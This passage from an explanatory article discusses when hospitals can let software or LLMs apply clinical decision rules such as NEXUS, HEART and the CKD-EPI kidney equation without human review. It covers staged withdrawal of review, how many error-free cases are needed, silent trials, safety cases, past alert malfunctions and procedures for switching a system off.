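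Patients should also be able to ask for a clinician without paying more or losing their place in the queue. Utah's agreement lets Doctronic's patients ask for a physician at any point, but Straight Arrow News reports that the company's platform charges extra for physician consultations. If that became normal, review by a person would depend on income. Downing similarly worries that AI could become the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, while wealthier patients keep seeing doctors in person.

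The patient's own doctor needs to know as well. Doctronic doesn't alert primary care doctors when it renews a prescription, and Pavelle said it leaves it to the patient to tell them. The renewal appears in Surescripts, but a doctor has to look for it there. A hospital that withholds an X-ray under an automated rule could instead put the decision and the five findings behind it in the discharge letter, where the next doctor to examine the neck would see them.

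## Testing a rule and removing review in stages

A hospital needs evidence from its own patients if it wants to defend running a rule without human review, whether to a court or to its own doctors. Collecting that evidence can take years, so the hospital should first decide whether the rule is a reasonable candidate for full automation.

### Which rules are candidates

Five questions decide most cases:

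1. Are all the findings in structured fields, and are the values recent?
2. Does any finding require judgement?
3. How severe is a wrong result, and can anyone reverse it?
4. Is there time to correct it?
5. What happens to these patients today?

The answers depend on the action as well as the rule, so the table pairs each rule with one.

| | Kidney function: order a repeat test | NEXUS: withhold the X-ray | HEART: send the patient home |
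|---|---|---|---|
| Structured findings | All | Usually none | Age and troponin |
| Judgement | Only in some exclusions | Intoxication, distracting injury | The patient's history |
| Worst result | Kidney disease found late | Paralysis | Death from a heart attack |
| Time to correct | Usually weeks | Possibly none after the patient leaves | Hours to days |
| Care today | The laboratory prints an estimate, which a busy doctor may overlook | A clinician examines the neck | A clinician takes the history and reads the ECG |

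The kidney calculation starts from creatinine. CKD-EPI, an American research collaboration, published this equation in 2021 to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age (× 1.012 for women)

Scr is creatinine in mg/dL, κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The laboratory's system holds all the inputs, and an unneeded repeat test only means another blood sample for the patient. The main difficulty is telling whether the equation applies to a patient. It assumes a stable creatinine level and typical muscle mass, so its estimates are unreliable in sudden kidney injury or after an amputation. Software can detect a sharp rise in creatinine but may have no record of the amputation.

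The case for automation would be weaker if the same estimate changed a drug dose. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* lets software start routine monitoring reminders within preset rules, but requires a clinician to review any warning about kidney function and drug doses. It lists withholding urgent care among the tasks no system should carry out alone. Hospitals are meant to adapt the list, and a hospital could argue that NEXUS identifies patients who don't need urgent imaging, but that argument assumes the software has the correct findings.

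NEXUS is a better candidate if the system may order an X-ray but never withhold one. Its mistakes would then mostly be unneeded X-rays, as long as a clinician still decides about everyone else. But this gives up most of the rule's benefit. If an examiner entered the five findings directly, there would be no extraction errors, and the main remaining obstacle would be the severity of a missed injury. Direct entry would not help HEART in the same way, because its history score is a judgement however someone records it.

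### What each stage has to show

A hospital can withdraw review in four stages. At each one, it should decide in advance which result would send the system back.

| Stage | What to measure | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs silently beside clinicians | Eligible patients found, findings compared with a separate examination, wrong decisions, share of cases escalated | A wrong clearance that nobody can explain and fix, or clearly worse accuracy than in earlier tests |
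| Clinicians approve every case | Changes they make in each direction, share of planted errors they catch, time per case | A serious error that a reviewer approved, or a catch rate too low for a clean record to mean much |
| The system acts, and clinicians soon review a random sample | Errors among cleared and treated patients, later visits to any hospital | A serious error, or a possible error rate above the agreed limit |
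| The system acts within fixed limits, with periodic audits | The same errors, actions outside the limits, time staff need to take over | Any action outside the limits, or a change that the tests didn't cover |

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model on new patients in its intended setting without affecting their care, and notes that no formal guidelines exist. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that a project called CANAIRI is developing guidelines and that the project's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

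*The silent trial* reports that the AUC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when researchers ran it silently on new patients. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent data sets. A rule that depends on notes could fail similarly at a hospital that uses a different note template.

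Silent running is also the best time to look for injuries that NEXUS software would miss, because clinicians still X-ray many of the patients the software would have cleared, and those X-rays show any fractures. Once the system withholds X-rays, most of this evidence is lost. Even during silent running, patients whom both the clinician and the software would clear may not get an X-ray, so the hospital has to phone them later or check for subsequent scans.

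The English health service already removes review in stages for DERM, an AI system that analyses magnified smartphone photographs of suspicious skin lesions. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion. A dermatologist reviews any lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. DERM could discharge about 30% of cases from the pathway. In 2023/24, 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people on the pathway waited over 28 days for an answer.

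NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises sites to consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". For patients with black or brown skin, the clinician's check should continue throughout the three-year evaluation. DERM appears to perform similarly for them, but they account for fewer of the cases so far. Keeping review for a group with limited evidence is a sensible precaution that hospitals could copy. "Local confidence" is less helpful because NHS England sets no numerical threshold for it, so two hospitals could withdraw review on very different evidence.

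Fixed limits could depend on the AI system's confidence in each case. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes research in which AI handled some cases alone on this basis. One approach improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. When an LLM has to read notes to apply a rule, it is safer to use limits that code can check, such as the patient's age or the presence of all five findings, because an LLM can be confident and wrong.

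### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system handles n cases without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 250 clean cases, the number in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a hospital can exclude only error rates above 1.2%. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. Each error raises the requirement:

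| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to exclude 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

The hospital has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the results look good, its upper bound on the error rate will be too low. Requiring zero errors can also reject a good system. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases.

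In the original NEXUS study, the rule cleared only about one patient in eight, so a department that applied it to ten patients a day would need more than six years to collect 3,000 cleared patients. The test would also require better performance than clinicians achieved with the rule in that study, where 8 of the 4,309 cleared patients (about 1 in 540) had an injury. A hospital should therefore count the errors that automation adds separately from the injuries that the rule misses even when applied correctly.

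To show that the system's sensitivity is above 99%, meaning that it misses fewer than 1% of injured patients, the hospital needs about 300 injured patients and no misses. At the original study's injury rate of 2.4%, that means about 12,500 trauma patients. Several hospitals could reach 300 sooner by pooling old records of known neck injuries, if they give the software only text that clinicians wrote before the scan, because later notes may mention the fracture.

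The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, 250 apparently clean cases exclude only rates above 1.7%. The formula further assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones and that the software stays the same. Three thousand clean cases with one version of an LLM are weak evidence about the next version, so the hospital has to restart the count after a change of model unless it can show that the change doesn't affect the findings.

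### Why agreement with physicians isn't enough

A physician's agreement with the system doesn't prove that the system is correct. If both rely on the same faulty note, they can both miss a fracture and send the patient home. When they disagree, the physician is sometimes the one who is wrong. The advantage of using agreement as a measure is speed, because physicians can judge a case the same day.

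Easy cases also raise the agreement rate. Suppose a system agrees with physicians in 99.5% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. Its overall agreement is 95.6% at a hospital where a fifth of the cases are hard, and 99.1% at one where 2% are. The second hospital might withdraw review because it sees fewer hard cases, even though the system agrees with physicians on those cases no more often there.

Patient outcomes have the same problem, because most patients do well whatever the system decides. A program that cleared everyone in the original NEXUS study would have been correct for 97.6% of patients while missing every injury. Hospitals should report results separately for patients with the condition and for cases near the threshold, and oversample hard cases if they are rare.

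*AI as an intervention* argues that an ideal evaluation measures patient outcomes and safety, and describes silent trials as a way to study a more immediate result that correlates with the outcome. That correlation can be weak. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. For NEXUS, the outcomes to count are missed injuries discovered later, harm from those injuries, and unneeded X-rays. Comparing these outcomes with those of patients who receive ordinary care would show whether the system is better or worse, though a trial large enough to compare rare injuries would need many hospitals.

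### A scope of practice and a safety case

Liu and Liu propose two documents to govern this process. An *automation scope of practice* records what a system may do and under which conditions. An *autonomy safety case* links that authority to evidence from the site where the system runs, and sets out the remaining risks. When the supporting conditions are not met, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action.

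*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes an earlier form of the scope of practice in four steps. First, staff divide the work into tasks. Second, they assign each task a tier based on its clinical risk and urgency, how easily someone can check the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the patient. Third, they look for reasons to require more review, such as irreversible harm or a conflict with a clinician's assessment. Finally, they decide who may act on the output and who must supervise. A task moves to a stricter tier if, for example, the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete.

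For the narrower uses of the kidney equation and NEXUS, entries that combine the two documents might look like this:

| Permission | Evidence from this hospital | Remaining risk | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a repeat creatinine test when the estimate first falls below 60 | No wrong or missed orders in 3,000 silent cases | Unusual muscle mass that the record doesn't mention | The laboratory changes its units, method or equation |
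| Order a neck X-ray when an examiner enters any NEXUS finding | No missed orders in 3,000 patients with a finding | Staff treat the lack of an order as clearance | Clinicians stop recording their own decision for the other patients |

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system that first ran silently, and its results informed the safety case that English standards require. Tying evidence to each permission makes it harder to use evidence for one permission to justify another. For example, proof that the system prioritises X-rays correctly would not justify letting it withhold them.

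Nobody has yet shown that either proposal makes patients safer. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether hospitals can manage the process, how much work it takes, and how it affects care. The earlier version came from a synthesis of the literature, without new data or formal expert consensus. In practice, the team that wants the system may also write the case for it, so someone outside that team should be able to reject it.

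### What can go wrong after release

In February 2013, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was demonstrating an alert that reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert did not appear for several test patients. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 but nobody updated the rule.

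The failure was hard to see because existing patients kept the old code and still triggered the alert. Only patients who started the drug after the change were affected, and the alert wasn't due until they had taken it for a year. The number of alerts then declined slowly as new patients replaced existing ones. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 alerts failed to appear. Fewer patients than that were affected, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The estimate doesn't measure how many patients were harmed.

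The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared and found another failure. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking to a lead-screening alert for two-year-olds by accident, without specifying which values should match. The alert stopped appearing for 850 days. The change log had no entry for the edit, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

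Faults that produced too many alerts were found much sooner. After one software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears, and users complained immediately. A fault that makes NEXUS software clear too many patients would resemble the silent failures, because nobody would receive an absurd message.

Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, though those who had may have been more likely to reply. Changes outside the hospital can also cause faults. A later series by Wright and colleagues describes an alert that suggested medication to help smokers quit if they weren't already taking any. The drug database then added a nasal spray for dry eyes that contains varenicline, a drug also used to help people quit smoking. The software counted the spray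 as a smoking treatment and suppressed the alert for patients who used it.

All these systems used ordinary coded rules. An LLM adds another component that can change, but the hospital still has to watch the rest:

- **Model.** The developer updates the LLM, and it starts reading "neck supple" as proof of no tenderness.
- **Record template.** A finding such as intoxication loses its own line in the notes.
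- **Laboratory unit.** A laboratory starts reporting creatinine in mg/dL, but the software still expects µmol/L. It reads a normal 1.2 as 1.2 µmol/L and calculates an impossible eGFR of about 350 for a 60-year-old man. Every patient's kidneys would appear healthy, so the software would order no repeat tests unless it also had an upper limit for plausible results.
- **Guideline.** The 2021 kidney equation dropped an adjustment for race. For a 70-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL, the estimate fell from about 32 to just under 30, the level below which doctors should not prescribe metformin.

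TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA will press for regular audits of AI clinical review tools, with possible triggers such as significant changes to models, training data or guidelines. The amiodarone failure began with a drug code, so those triggers would not have caught it. A hospital should also require a check whenever anyone changes a template, code list, unit or connected system.

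Fixed test cases with known answers can run every night and after each change. Staff also need to keep creating new test cases through the ordinary screens, because old ones can miss a fault. A test patient who had received amiodarone before November 2009 would have kept the old code, and the broken alert would have passed the test.

#### Auditing the patients the system cleared

Counting alerts or X-rays can show that a rule has stopped running, but not that it has lost a little sensitivity. To detect that, the hospital has to follow up the patients whom the system cleared. It can phone them after a week or two, search for later scans and admissions at neighbouring hospitals, and check every neck fracture diagnosed late to see whether the system had cleared the patient.

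X-raying a random tenth of cleared patients would give cleaner evidence, but it would expose people to radiation they probably don't need. The evidence would also accumulate slowly. A hospital with ten NEXUS patients a day would do about 46 extra X-rays a year, and finding no missed injuries among them would rule out only error rates above roughly 6%. Following up every cleared patient is therefore more useful for a single hospital.

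An overall error rate can hide a problem in one group, and an individual clinician would rarely notice it because each sees only a few of the patients. If 3,000 clean cases include 150 patients who needed an interpreter, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% overall but 2% for those patients. The hospital should set a minimum number of cases for each group whose notes or findings may differ, such as older people and patients who don't speak the staff's language, and keep review for any group that hasn't reached its minimum.

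Whether hospitals do this work is unclear. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting and retirement plans, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. According to Kallur's summary, the AMA's October framework recommends frequently reassessing both the evidence and the authority based on it. Unless someone has protected time for this reassessment, permission given after careful testing could remain in place long after the evidence is out of date.

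### Stopping the system

Stopping an automated rule is safe only if staff can take over the work. When TPP disabled the faulty QRISK2 calculator in British general practices, doctors could still use the online version, which the error had not affected, according to the letter that Pulse reproduced. A hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around unattended decisions may have no such alternative ready, and its remaining doctors could be too few or too out of practice to take over.

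*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes reducing a system's authority as the capacity to correct its errors declines. For example, if too few doctors are on duty to take over the system's cases, it should lose some permissions before anything goes wrong. It should still monitor patients, keep track of unfinished tasks and escalate problems. The proposal is untested. Reducing automation when staff are scarce also gives them more work, so a hospital would need spare staff it could call in.

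When a NEXUS system is stopped, a clinician should make the decision for every new patient, and staff should see a clear notice that the software is off. Staff also need a list of the patients it recently cleared, starting with those still in the building. The hospital can test this by switching the software off for one unannounced shift each month and measuring how long patients wait and whether clinicians still apply the rule correctly. If clinicians can't manage such a shift, the hospital should restore routine review until they can.
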